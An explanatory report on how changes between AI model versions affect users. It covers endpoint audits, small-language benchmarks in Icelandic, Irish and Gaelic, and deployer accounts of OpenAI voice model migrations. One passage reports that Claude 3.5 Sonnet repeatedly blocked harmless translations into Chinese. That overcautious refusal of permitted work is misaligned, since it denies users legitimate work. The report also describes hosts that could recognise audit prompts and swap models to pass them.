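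In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Meta's open-weight Llama models. They requested ten continuations of each of 25 short Wikipedia passages in five major European languages. They also gave the smaller models programming tasks and general instructions. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Answers from 11 endpoints differed significantly from those of Meta's released weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the answers from its version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimizations that alter the answers. Liang co-founded Together, one of these companies, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and reports that Together did not see the results before publication.

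Chauvin and colleagues used a much cheaper method on 189 endpoints, which tracks the probabilities of the first token. They estimate that checking one endpoint hourly costs $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method and $332 for a hundred multiple-choice algebra questions. In trials on small models, it reliably detected the removal of one weight in a thousand, while Gao and colleagues' method was reliable only when half the weights were removed. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities.

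In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) present a later method that needs only the text of the replies. They look for prompts where two tokens tie for most probable, because at a low temperature a tiny change in the model is then enough to change the reply. They report costs thirty times lower than those of existing methods.

All these methods can miss faults that affect only a small share of requests. During the first weeks of Claude's routing error, an hourly test would have reached a wrong server about once every five days, too rarely to change a daily average much. Even if every misrouted answer had been recognizable, a tester would have needed about 370 independent requests for a 95% chance of seeing one.

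The choice of prompt also affects how easily a change can be detected. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested whether a small Qwen model had been compressed from 16 bits to 4. With a prompt that allowed varied answers, 42% of the compressed model's replies were flagged, so about 72 requests would be enough to detect a host that used it for a tenth of its traffic. With a prompt that allowed little variation, only 6% were flagged, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5%.

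Passing the test therefore offers only weak reassurance. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns that a pass does not prove a reseller is serving the model it claims to, since the test covers only the sampled prompts. A host could also recognize the test prompts and use the original model only for those. A test of the models' own endpoints would have missed all three changes to Claude Code, because Anthropic had made them in the product.

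A detected change does not necessarily mean that the model got worse. Chauvin and colleagues' method flagged an endpoint at the host Chutes where the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converted tokens to text. Gao and colleagues found that the distance they measured between two endpoints accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how far the endpoints' accuracy differed on programming tasks, and it did not indicate which endpoint was better. To find out which is better, a tester has to score the answers, as the 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did, on the tasks that users depend on.

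## Icelandic, Irish and other languages across model versions

In 2025 the Icelandic company Miðeind ran its translation service on an old version of Claude because it had found the newer ones worse at Icelandic. A year later an Irish state agency reported a similar decline in models' Irish. But other researchers measured large gains in languages that earlier models could barely write. Many of these comparisons rely on small or flawed tests, which can make a better model look worse or hide a real decline.

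### Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Icelandic

Ingólfsdóttir, Jónsson and colleagues (2025) describe Miðeind's translation system, Erlendur, in *Miðeind at WMT25 General Machine Translation Task and Terminology Translation Task*. They chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, because they found it better at Icelandic than any other version of Claude, including the newer Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus. It also ranked highest among the Claude models on Miðeind's *Icelandic LLM leaderboard*, though the paper does not give the margin.

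The leaderboard averages six tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Size | Top-ranked model in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande-IS | Fill a blank using common sense | About 1,000 sentences | 92.8% |
| Error detection | Say whether a sentence contains a grammatical error | 200 sentences | 71.5% |
| Inflection | Put an adjective and noun into four cases, singular and plural | 300 pairs | 90.8% |
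| Belebele | Answer multiple-choice questions about a passage | 900 questions | 93.9% |
| ARC-Challenge-IS | Answer multiple-choice science questions | About 1,200 questions | 93.9% |
| WikiQA-IS | Answer questions on Icelandic history and culture | 1,900 questions | 52.7% |

The top model scored above 90% on four of the tests, which left little room for a better model to score noticeably higher. Error detection scores had more room to improve, but with 200 sentences, chance alone moves a score of 70% by about three points. If two versions made unrelated mistakes, their scores would have to differ by about nine points to show clearly that one was better.

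The older Claude also seemed to do better at WMT25, the 2025 round of an annual machine translation contest. In English-to-Icelandic translation, a human translator came first, Gemini 2.5 Pro second and Erlendur third. GPT-4.1 was so close behind Erlendur that chance could explain the difference. Claude 4 finished between eighth and tenth.

These ranks do not isolate the effect of the model version, because Erlendur adds several steps to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It first has the model analyze the text's style and subject and pick out key terms and idioms. It then looks up words in an English-Icelandic dictionary, finds matching terms in a glossary, and adds all of this to the translation prompt. Finally, a separate program corrects the grammar, because language models still invent Icelandic words and choose wrong endings.

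Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not compete on its own in 2025, so these additions could account for the whole difference. Running Claude 4 inside Erlendur would have been a fairer comparison. The older model did compete alone in 2024, scoring 81.9 out of 100, according to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* The best machine system scored 84.9 that year, and human translators scored 93.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was strong for its time, but scores from different years are not directly comparable.

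The evidence for Miðeind's preference comes mainly from its own experience and its leaderboard. This evidence is useful because Miðeind's staff speak Icelandic and work with these models daily, but it is weaker than the contest ranks make it look.

After seeing the preliminary WMT25 results, Miðeind switched Erlendur to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025. A deployer limited to Claude would have had to move to a newer version, and Miðeind had found the newer versions available that summer worse at Icelandic.

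Miðeind could switch models easily because it had designed Erlendur to work with different ones. It had already done so during the contest, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept blocking harmless translations into Chinese and the team used GPT-4.1 for them. Some other workarounds suited only one model. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not produce the Icelandic closing quotation mark, so the prompt asked for French quotation marks and Erlendur converted them afterwards. A deployer that changes models has to check whether the new model still needs such instructions and whether it needs others.

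### How a flawed test distorts a comparison

Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have had an advantage on one of the six leaderboard tests because it translated the science questions into Icelandic. A model might follow its own phrasing more easily than another model's. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* reports the source of the translation but does not measure any such advantage.

For that paper, three researchers with backgrounds in Icelandic linguistics examined samples from twelve Icelandic benchmarks and rated each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. They rated 55% of Miðeind's science questions as valid and 7% as severely flawed. For another translation of the same questions, used by the European leaderboard project EuroEval, they rated only 20% as valid and 37% as severely flawed. One question in that translation was the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. They found no valid items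 in an Icelandic version of HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

Human involvement made a clear difference. The researchers found no severely flawed items in WinoGrande-IS, which people had translated and adapted. The raters knew which tests were machine-translated, which may have influenced them, and their agreement with one another was questionable on three of the benchmarks. But some errors are obvious to any reader. Miðeind's version changes Louis Pasteur's name to "Louis Guðmundsson", so a question about his method for treating milk no longer mentions him.

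Errors like these can hide a loss. Suppose that a share *e* of the answers in a yes-or-no test are wrong, and that a model's own mistakes are unrelated to them. A model that is right with probability *a* then gets a measured score of

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

If a fifth of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong and an update lowers a model's true accuracy from 90% to 80%, the measured score falls only from 74% to 68%. A small test could easily miss that six-point drop.

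Translation errors in a test can also make an improved model appear worse if the old model shares the test's mistakes. In an Icelandic item from Belebele, the correct answer is the country Turkey, but the translation gives the word for the bird. A model that relies on English might choose the bird anyway, while one that reads Icelandic more closely might reject it and lose the point. Suppose that 10 of 100 questions have faults like this. The old version gives the expected answer to all ten and answers 80 of the other 90 correctly, so it scores 90. The new version gives the expected answer to none of the ten and answers 85 of the other 90 correctly, so it scores 85 despite being better at Icelandic.

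The audit did not measure how much such errors change the ranking of models. The severely flawed science questions make up 7% of one of the six tests on Miðeind's leaderboard, so they alone could move a model's average by at most about 1.2 points. Without the scores of Claude 3.5 and Claude 4, there is no way to tell whether a shift of that size would change their ranking. WinoGrande-IS and the inflection test would give a cleaner comparison of the two models. The researchers did not audit the inflection test, but it requires a model to produce Icelandic endings, which is closer to what a translator needs than answering multiple-choice science questions.

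Tests that use another language model as a judge can also mislead, because the judge may not rate answers as speakers would. GPT-4o drafted the questions in WikiQA-IS, which people then corrected, and it also grades the answers. In *Qomhrá* (2025), a project to build an Irish language model, Irish speakers ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro highest among commercial models, but AI judges' ratings disagreed with theirs. The *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), however, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgments closely matched people's preferences. Scores on its tests also agreed well with people's ratings of how useful the models were, especially scores on questions from Estonian state exams. An AI judge that works in one small language may therefore fail in another, so someone has to check it against speakers' ratings in each language.

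### Claude and Gemini in Irish

On June 2, 2026, Údarás na Gaeltachta (2026), the state agency that develops Ireland's Irish-speaking areas, joined two universities and independent researchers in launching a public leaderboard of language models. The agency warned in its announcement that a newer model is not necessarily better at Irish. It gave the example of Claude 3.7, which "appeared to perform at a lower level than 3.5 on many Irish tasks". It also said that progress across three of Meta's Llama models had been uneven on one test.

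The agency did not give scores or name the tasks on which Claude declined, so its remark does not show whether the loss was large or even beyond chance. The remark matters mainly because it agrees with Miðeind's finding, in an unrelated language, that Claude 3.5 did better than a version that replaced it.

Another test also found Claude 3.5 strong in Irish. In *Silicon in Irish (Part 2)*, the blogger caideiseach reports results on more than 1,100 grammar questions, with answers checked first by AI and then by hand. Claude 3.5 scored 73.1%, the highest among models that did not reason before answering, but its small lead over GPT-4.1, which scored 71.8%, could be due to chance.

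OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 did better, scoring about 79% and 78%. Their largest advantage was in the past tense, where they averaged 75%, compared with 40% for the two leading non-reasoning models. Forming the Irish past tense requires choosing the right stem, often changing its first consonant, and remembering the exceptions. Writing out these steps may help a model, although the models also differed in other ways. An update that reduces how much a model reasons by default could therefore look like a loss of Irish grammar.

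University College Cork's *Open Day Presentation* describes a student project that appears to be the same leaderboard. It has five tests, including one for safety, so a model's overall rank may reflect more than its ability in Irish. Two of the other tests show how much results can vary by task.

*Irish-BLiMP* (McGiff, Tran and colleagues, 2025) tests grammar with 1,020 pairs of sentences written by fluent speakers. The sentences in each pair differ in one point of grammar, and the model must choose the correct one. For example, "poor girl" is *cailín bocht*, not *cailín bhocht*. GPT-5 scored highest of the models tested, with 73.5%, compared with 90.1% for three native speakers. Since guessing gives 50%, answering 47% of the pairs correctly and guessing the rest would give about the same score as GPT-5's. The researchers had turned GPT-5's reasoning down or off, so it might have done better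 with more. Its score cannot be compared with Claude 3.5's 73.1% on caideiseach's questions, which required answers in the model's own words.

The other test, *IRLBench* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), uses questions in Irish and English from the Leaving Certificate, Ireland's final school exam. Models had to write full answers, which the researchers scored with the official marking scheme. The best model was right 55.8% of the time in Irish and 76.2% in English. Models gave a valid Irish answer less than 80% of the time, a problem that a multiple-choice test could not reveal.

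In the leaderboard's first results, a small model, Gemini Flash, also ranked ahead of every larger one. Údarás na Gaeltachta suggested that making a model larger may improve its English at the expense of languages like Irish. The agency repeated the suggestion four weeks later in *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), after Gemini 3 Flash also beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro.

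Evidence from elsewhere does not support this as a general rule. On caideiseach's questions, o3 scored 78% and the smaller o3-mini 31%. *GaelEval* (Devine, Lamb and colleagues, 2026) tested models in Scottish Gaelic, a close relative of Irish. GPT-5 got 69.2% of its grammar questions right, GPT-5 Mini 47.5% and GPT-5 Nano 36.7%. Gemini 3 Pro was slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Flash in grammar, while Flash was ahead in translation into Gaelic. The two Gemini models may have been trained differently, and a comparison of two models cannot show how size affects performance in a language.

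In the June update, the Claude family had more than recovered in Irish, as Opus 4.8 was stronger overall than any Claude model tested before it. But Opus is Anthropic's larger and more expensive line, so a deployer that had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have had to pay more for the improvement.

In the same update, GPT-5 fell from second place to sixth because four newly added models entered the top five. GPT-5 itself had not changed. One of the new entries, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was an older model that the agency had not included before. A lower rank shows that users have better alternatives, unlike a lower score on the same questions, which may mean that a model update has removed an ability.

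### Kinyarwanda, Polish and Chinese

The clearest gains are in languages in which earlier models were nearly useless. RWS, a translation company that also sells AI training data and evaluation, rated models in eight languages in late 2024 and later repeated the test with newer models. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Kwiecień (2026) report the second round in *Multilingual LLM synthetic data generation study 2.0*. Eight models each produced 100 texts for every combination of language and task. Three professional linguists rated each text from 1 to 5 without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

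In Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, the models in the first round could barely produce coherent text. In the second round, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.71 for short paragraphs and 4.53 for conversations, while people who wrote under time pressure and without an editor scored around 4.5 across the languages. Other companies' models had improved less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 4.37 for paragraphs but only 3.59 for conversations, and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B scored 1.70 for conversations.

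GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly in some languages with far more text. Its Chinese paragraphs scored 3.81, while the next-lowest model's scored 4.75. It often put spaces where punctuation belonged, and more than 30% of its paragraphs in Chinese received one of the two lowest grammar ratings. In Polish, the linguists complained of sentences that read like literal translations, although the prompts were in Polish. In Tamil, GPT-5 came last, behind Mistral Small 3.2, which is small enough for many companies to run themselves.

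RWS says that GPT-5 fell behind smaller models on several writing tasks where its predecessor, GPT-4o, had been competitive. This is limited evidence of a regression because the two rounds of testing differed. The paragraph task was new, so GPT-4o had no score on it. The conversation task appeared in both rounds, but RWS had changed the output format, enlarged the group of raters and replaced the other models. GPT-4o may have compared well in 2024 partly because the other models were weaker. To show a loss, RWS would have had to give GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same prompts and have the same raters judge their answers in a mixed set.

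GPT-5's other results suggest that it retained its knowledge of these languages. It came first at rewriting numbers and abbreviations as spoken words, and second in translation. Its translations into Chinese averaged 4.39, well above the score for its Chinese paragraphs. The missing punctuation may therefore have been a habit limited to some tasks. A deployer could perhaps correct it with an instruction, but RWS did not test this.

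RWS's finding that strengths had shifted between tasks is credible because the differences in Chinese are far larger than the margin of error. RWS does have a financial interest, since it advises customers to re-evaluate models with every release and would profit if they did. Companies that used GPT-5 to write Chinese dialogue would have had reason to complain, even though those that used it to translate would have been satisfied.

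RWS researchers followed up in August 2026 with a larger benchmark. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models in 30 languages, covering releases from May 2024 to June 2026. In the translation test, a model translates English sentences into another language and then back into English, and three other models score how much of the meaning survived. These three compare only English texts, so scoring doesn't require proficiency in Fijian or Kinyarwanda. In a sample of 300 translations, their scores agreed fairly well with those of professional annotators (a correlation of 0.78).

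Models still lost more meaning in languages with little text, but the gap narrowed with successive releases. This finding is more convincing because the researchers based their headline results on the 50 sentences that four recent models had handled worst. That choice counts against the newest models, so it is unlikely to have produced the improvement. A known weakness of the method is that a model can make a mistake when translating into a language and reverse it when translating back, so a good result does not guarantee that a speaker would accept the translation in between.

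Models that translated well could also judge grammar poorly. In the second test, models judged whether difficult sentences written by linguists were grammatically correct. Each model's score was the correlation between its judgments and the correct answers, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.36, and most were near chance. The models usually erred by accepting ungrammatical sentences. The linguists had selected sentences that were hard for current models, so the result exaggerates how often models miss ordinary errors. Still, an editor who uses a model to check Finnish or Kyrgyz might not benefit from an update that improves translation.

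Other results from 2026 also show that newer models are better overall, but the gains are mostly in Google's models. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4 out of 100 when translating through African and South American languages with little available text, while the next-best model scored 43.7. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell more in low-resource languages than in others, but Gemini 3 Flash lost less accuracy than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

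When one family of models is this far ahead, speakers of the smallest languages have few alternatives if an update makes it worse. Miðeind had several models to choose from in Icelandic, but a deployer working in Kinyarwanda in 2025 might have found only one that could hold a conversation.

Changing models can also change the price. Providers charge by the token, and each divides text into tokens differently. Burkert and colleagues estimate that the same text in Khmer, the language of Cambodia, can cost about six times as much with one provider as with another, even at the same price per token. An update can reduce this extra cost, as updates to Llama and Mistral models did between the two RWS rounds. For a small organization, a model that writes its language well but costs several times more may not be a workable replacement.

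### Seven updates in Scottish Gaelic

Few studies test enough versions in one language to show how often an update makes a model worse. *GaelEval* allows a rough count, because Devine and colleagues tested several generations of models on the same three tasks. The first was 120 multiple-choice questions about grammar and idiom. The second was translating 908 episodes of a podcast for learners, which they compared with professional translations using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlapping words and phrases. The third was 1,087 quiz questions on Gaelic culture.

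| Update | Grammar, % correct | Translation into Gaelic, BLEU | Culture, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-4.1 | 50.0 → 42.5 | 52.4 → 65.4 | 63.9 → 66.2 |
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5 | 42.5 → 69.2 | 65.4 → 56.9 | 66.2 → 85.3 |
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.2 | 69.2 → 43.3 | 56.9 → 61.2 | 85.3 → 66.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini → GPT-4.1 Mini | 34.2 → 24.2 | 34.0 → 38.9 | 43.1 → 47.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini → GPT-5 Mini | 24.2 → 47.5 | 38.9 → 49.2 | 47.9 → 71.5 |
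| GPT-4.1 Nano → GPT-5 Nano | 30.0 → 36.7 | 33.9 → 42.6 | 34.9 → 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 3 Flash | 61.7 → 79.2 | 65.5 → 71.5 | 79.9 → 91.4 |

Five of the 21 scores fell, and four of the seven updates included at least one decline. The grammar test had only 120 questions, so chance could explain the declines from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and between their Mini versions. The other three declines are too large for chance to explain, and they occurred in two updates, both to OpenAI's main models. This count covers one language and mostly one company, so it cannot give a general rate, but it shows that such losses are not freak events.

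Each of the three updates to OpenAI's main models improved either grammar or translation and made the other worse. A Gaelic-speaking teacher who wanted a grammar exercise checked would probably have welcomed the change from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, while a translator might have preferred the old model.

The most striking drop was from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, which answered 31 fewer grammar questions correctly and did just as badly when the instructions were in English. It also scored 19 points lower on the culture quiz, even though it had written the quiz, which might have been expected to help. The researchers marked badly formatted replies as wrong, as in the 2023 study of GPT-4's code, but GPT-5.2 followed the required format well enough to translate hundreds of transcripts.

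Less reasoning is a plausible cause of the loss in GPT-5.2. Devine and colleagues tested every model at its default settings. According to *M-GATE*, GPT-5 reasons by default, whereas users can set GPT-5.2's reasoning anywhere from none to high. If GPT-5.2 did little or no reasoning by default, its grammatical ability may have been intact, and a deployer could have recovered it by raising the reasoning setting, as users of Claude Code could in March 2026. But this explanation does not fit every result. Burkert and colleagues found that reasoning reliably improves translation, yet GPT-5.2 translated into Gaelic better than GPT-5. Running GPT-5.2 again with high reasoning would show how much of the loss remained.

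The decline in translation scores from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 also has more than one possible explanation. The podcast transcripts are on the public web, so GPT-4.1 may have been trained on some of them. A model that has memorized a published translation gets a high BLEU score without being better at Gaelic, and a successor that has memorized less of it will seem to have declined. BLEU also penalizes a good translation that is worded differently from the professional one.

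Native speakers may not notice even a large gain on such a test. Gemini 3 Pro got 83.3% of the grammar questions right, while fluent speakers averaged 78.1%. The twelve people who had spoken Gaelic since early childhood averaged 70.9%, and the seven advanced speakers, most of whom had learned it as adults, averaged 82.6%. The groups are small, but the test seems to reward the formal grammar that people learn in class. On the items testing questions and tags such as "isn't it?", which matter more in conversation, Gemini 3 Pro was right half the time and the speakers 85% of the time. An update could raise the total score while making the model's everyday Gaelic worse.

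How long a loss lasts also varies. GPT-4.1's low grammar score disappeared with GPT-5 and returned with GPT-5.2, but neither successor matched GPT-4.1 in translation into Gaelic. In Icelandic, Miðeind still preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. In Irish, Claude had recovered by version 4.8, possibly earlier.

Models have generally improved in these languages since 2024, and most losses found so far affect particular tasks in particular versions. But an old model can be retired before a newer one recovers what was lost. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, and eight months later Údarás na Gaeltachta reported that Opus 4.8 was better at Irish.

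## OpenAI's voice models and the deployers who had to change version

In 2026, two companies that ran voice agents on OpenAI's models reported that the recommended replacements performed worse in that role. Both had tested one snapshot thoroughly and built their products on it. Neither published its data, so their reports are weak evidence about the models, but they show in detail why a deployer may be unable to adopt a newer model.

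The models take in speech and produce speech directly. In older systems, one program transcribes the caller, another writes an answer and a third reads it aloud, so a deployer can replace one and keep the others. With a single voice model, a new version can change the accent, grammar and judgment at once. The deployer supplies a prompt with instructions and facts about the business, and a list of tools, which are actions the model can take in the deployer's software, such as booking an appointment. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the action and its details.

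In 2025, OpenAI released the first full-size snapshot in its `gpt-realtime` family, `gpt-realtime-2025-08-28`, and the first mini, a cheaper model called `gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06`. A second mini followed in December. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), version 1.5 came out on February 23, 2026, version 2 on May 7, and versions 2.1 and 2.1-mini on July 6.

### Telephone agents in Romanian

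The first case comes from *Realtime regression in non-English production voice agents* (Ted_Papan, 2026), which a deployer posted on OpenAI's developer forum on May 10. The company ran Romanian-language telephone agents on the October mini and was installing them at a few dozen sites for one large client. It said it had chosen that snapshot after thousands of hours of testing. OpenAI was going to shut the snapshot down on July 23. The listed replacement was the alias `gpt-realtime-mini`, which pointed to the December snapshot.

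Ted_Papan found the December snapshot's Romanian worse but considered that manageable. Its serious fault was making up facts about clients' businesses. In one test, it told a patient that a clinic had a neurology department, although the information it had been given listed none. The October snapshot had not done this in the same type of call.

A forum user called vb, who did not claim to speak for OpenAI, answered within the hour. vb had seen no retirement notice for the October snapshot and advised staying on it. When Ted_Papan pointed out the notice, vb apologized and suggested waiting for a newer snapshot or rereading OpenAI's advice on prompts. Another user recommended version 2. Ted_Papan replied that it cost about three times as much per token, and that the agents had to stay cheaper than Romanian workers on the minimum wage. The company expected to spend about $50,000 a month with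 OpenAI by the third quarter, so the same traffic would have cost around $150,000 a month on version 2.

Nobody in the thread identified themselves as OpenAI staff. In the last post, dated June 2 on OpenAI's forum, Ted_Papan wrote that support and enterprise sales had not responded. By then, the replacement was also getting appointments wrong, and the company was considering other providers even at a higher price per minute.

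OpenAI shut down the October snapshot on schedule. By August it had changed the recommended replacement to 2.1-mini, which had come out 17 days before the shutdown. On July 20 it had also announced that it would shut down `gpt-realtime-mini` on January 20, 2027, so a deployer that had followed the original recommendation would have to move again within six months.

### Spoken commands in a planning program

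The second deployer sells WebPlanning-AI, a voice-controlled planning program. In *Gpt-realtime now shows "Deprecated"*, posted in the summer of 2026, it reported how often each version turned a spoken command into the right tool call. The August 2025 snapshot succeeded 98% to 100% of the time and took at most four to six seconds. Version 1.5 succeeded about 75% of the time. Version 2 succeeded 0% to 20% of the time and took up to 14 seconds. The deployer rated version 2.1 even lower but gave no figure.

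Version 2 often ignored rules about when a tool call needed a particular detail. It also tended to announce what it was about to do, and these announcements and its reasoning together added about six seconds to each call. The deployer thought OpenAI had built the newer models for conversation, while its own product needed the same command to produce the same action every time. It did not think the newer models were worse in general.

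OpenAI plans to shut down the August snapshot on January 20, 2027, and recommends version 2.1, which this deployer had found the worst. Another deployer replied in the thread that 2.1-mini had failed when used for automated sales calls. The model narrated its script to the people it called, saying things like "Bringing you into the identity step…", and skipped parts of the dialogue. Going back to the old mini fixed this immediately.

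The August snapshot may not have been entirely stable either. In *Regression in Realtime API Model Behavior*, a deployer with a similar scheduling product complained that the snapshot had become unreliable in early January 2026, for example by wrongly answering that March 19 and 20 were not consecutive days. Either its performance had recovered by the summer or the two deployers needed different things from it.

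### The improvements OpenAI reported

OpenAI had announced gains in the same abilities that these deployers said had declined. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) compared the December mini with the October one, as Ted_Papan did. On OpenAI's internal tests, the December snapshot was 18.6 percentage points better at following instructions and 12.9 points better at tool calls. The forum post *gpt-realtime-1.5 is live in Realtime API* lists figures for version 1.5, which also come from internal testing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ships API upgrades targeting voice reliability and agent speed for developers*.

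OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) reported that version 2 scored higher on Big Bench Audio, which tests reasoning, and Audio MultiChallenge, which tests longer conversations. The newsletter *Model Drop* gives the scores.

| New version | Compared with | OpenAI's figures | Deployers' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini, December 2025 | Mini, October 2025 | Instructions +18.6 points; tool calls +12.9 points | Worse Romanian; invented departments |
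| 1.5 | Original, August 2025 | Instructions +7%; transcribing letters and digits +10.23%; reasoning +5% | Correct tool calls 98–100% → about 75%; more French callers hung up |
| 2 | 1.5 | Reasoning 81.4% → 96.6%; long conversations 34.7% → 48.5% | Correct tool calls about 75% → 0–20% |

### How a better model can fail a deployer

The French result in the table comes from the best-controlled of these comparisons. A company used a voice agent to talk to customers waiting in its call-center queue. The company randomly assigned calls to the original model or version 1.5, with the same prompts and tools. Of the 716 callers who reached the original model, 74 hung up (10.3%), compared with 78 of the 507 who reached version 1.5 (15.4%). A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The company agreed that version 1.5 made tool calls faster and transcribed letters and digits better.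 Based on recordings, it suspected that version 1.5's less natural French intonation had put callers off.

OpenAI's tests could have recorded a real gain without revealing this loss, because scores for reasoning or following instructions do not measure how French sounds. Deployers working in Dutch, Hebrew and Japanese made similar complaints about version 1.5. The Japanese team's automated tests also showed a 10% drop in accuracy. The team thought better prompts could probably fix that, but it went back to the original model because version 1.5 sounded like a foreigner speaking Japanese.

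A fault outside the model can also affect one language more than another. In *Gpt-realtime-2 splits acknowledgment + next-step into separate turns*, a thread about long silences during calls, a deployer found that version 2 sometimes stopped mid-sentence in Danish. The records showed that a content filter had cut off a harmless greeting. The deployer believed the filter made more such mistakes outside English but gave no comparison with English.

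The reasoning setting is another likely cause. OpenAI measured version 2's gains at its two highest reasoning levels, "high" and "xhigh", but the default is "low", so a deployer that changed only the model's name was running a different configuration from the one OpenAI had tested. OpenAI's *Voice prompting* advises customers to choose low "instead of the default", which wrongly implies that the default is another level, and an answer in *GPT-realtime model default reasoning* noted that the technical reference did not mention the default. The deployer that reported the long silences in version 2 could not change the level because the software connecting it to OpenAI did not offer the setting.

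More reasoning might improve WebPlanning-AI's results, but version 2 takes 2.33 seconds to start speaking at the high reasoning level, compared with 1.12 seconds at minimal, according to *Model Drop*. WebPlanning-AI did not mention which level it had used.

The prompts may matter most. OpenAI warns that version 2 reads instructions more literally than earlier models, so prompts that used to work may need restructuring. For example, an instruction to "always ask for confirmation before doing anything" can make it ask permission for a harmless lookup. The sales caller's prompt told the agent to continue if the person agreed, "e.g., 'Yes'", and 2.1-mini tended to look for that exact word and miss other ways of agreeing. A model that follows instructions better can therefore do worse with a prompt that relied on its predecessor to infer what the writer meant.

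Adjusting prompts for a new version can make a large difference. In OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API*, the property company Zillow reported that its success rate on difficult calls rose from 69% to 95% with version 2, but only "after prompt optimization". WebPlanning-AI did not report whether it had rewritten its prompts for each version. A score near zero from a model that does well elsewhere suggests a mismatch with the prompt, the settings or the scoring, and fixing it may recover part of the loss.

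### What would make the reports strong evidence

People who had trouble with a model's retirement are more likely to post about it on a forum than those whose migration went smoothly, so the threads cannot show how common these losses are. Both deployers could still make their own cases much stronger.

Ted_Papan offered to share transcripts and recordings of "comparable flows", but one invented department is not enough to show how often the model invents things. The company would need to put the same questions, with the same prompt and business data, to both snapshots many times. Suppose the old version invents a service in 1% of calls and the new one in 5%. With 50 test calls each, a tester would probably see one invention or none from the old version and two or three from the new, too few to tell the versions apart. With 500 calls each, the expected counts would be 5 and 25, a difference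 unlikely to be due to chance. Native speakers should also rate the Romanian without knowing which version produced it.

Chance is a smaller concern for WebPlanning-AI, because a fall from nearly 100% to 20% would be far too large to be luck even on a test of only 20 commands. But the deployer did not publish the number of commands, the prompts or the scoring rules. Repeated runs would still help, because the original model is less predictable than the deployer implied by calling it "deterministic". OpenAI's *Developer notes on the Realtime API* explains that customers can no longer set the temperature, so they cannot lower it to make answers more uniform.

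It would be most useful to test each new version a second time, with a prompt rewritten for it and a suitable reasoning level. Reusing the old prompt, as in the 2023 study of GPT-4, shows what the switch would break but not what the new model can do. The deployers mostly reported what broke, while OpenAI's figures come closer to measuring the new models' abilities.

### What pinning and migration cost

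Pinning the October snapshot kept Ted_Papan's callers off the December one for seven months. The delay would have solved the problem only if an affordable model with equally good Romanian had appeared before July 23. Waiting also lets differences between versions build up. WebPlanning-AI now has to move directly from the original model to version 2.1, skipping two releases it had rejected.

OpenAI says some customers may be able to keep a model after its shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity, and refers them to its sales team. Ted_Papan had already written to enterprise sales and received no answer. A company competing on price also might not be able to afford dedicated capacity.

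Moving a tuned prompt to another model takes a lot of work. OpenAI advises customers to restructure the prompt, check every tool's name and settings, delete outdated examples and compare representative conversations from before and after. The sales caller spent a couple of weeks on its move. In a reply to OpenAI's *New Realtime models on the API*, it described rewriting almost every rule for moving from one step of a call to the next. The results improved considerably, but the old mini still worked better.

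One failed step can outweigh several improvements. Another deployer in that thread found that 2.1-mini followed its rules more consistently than the old mini and understood Portuguese names better. But with the same prompt and tools, the new model would take an order, confirm it with the caller and then say it could not register the order.

Some companies offer their customers more than one model, which adds work. In *Giving up on Realtime*, a deployer said that the mini model needed different prompts from the full-size one, and that maintaining two sets for every role was unsustainable. The deployer withdrew the mini. While answering calls for a luxury property firm, that model had been willing to discuss making pizza. A respondent who signed as Mark G. said there was no date for a new mini and that he had passed the feedback to "the team".

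Deployers also have to repeat much of their testing each time a model is replaced. Ted_Papan's company had spent thousands of hours on a snapshot that OpenAI shut down nine and a half months after the date in its name. A large firm can spread that cost over many customers, but a small one working in Romanian has fewer customers and can't rely on tests that others have run in English.

WebPlanning-AI may be able to switch to version 1.5, which OpenAI's retirement notice does not recommend. Version 1.5 does not reason before it speaks, costs the same as the original, and had no shutdown date as of November 2026. It got about 75% of the commands right, apparently without a prompt written for it, so tuning the prompt might fix some of the errors. Ted_Papan's company could not make the equivalent switch because OpenAI never released a mini model for version 1.5.

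## GPT-4o: a changed personality, a rollback and a retirement

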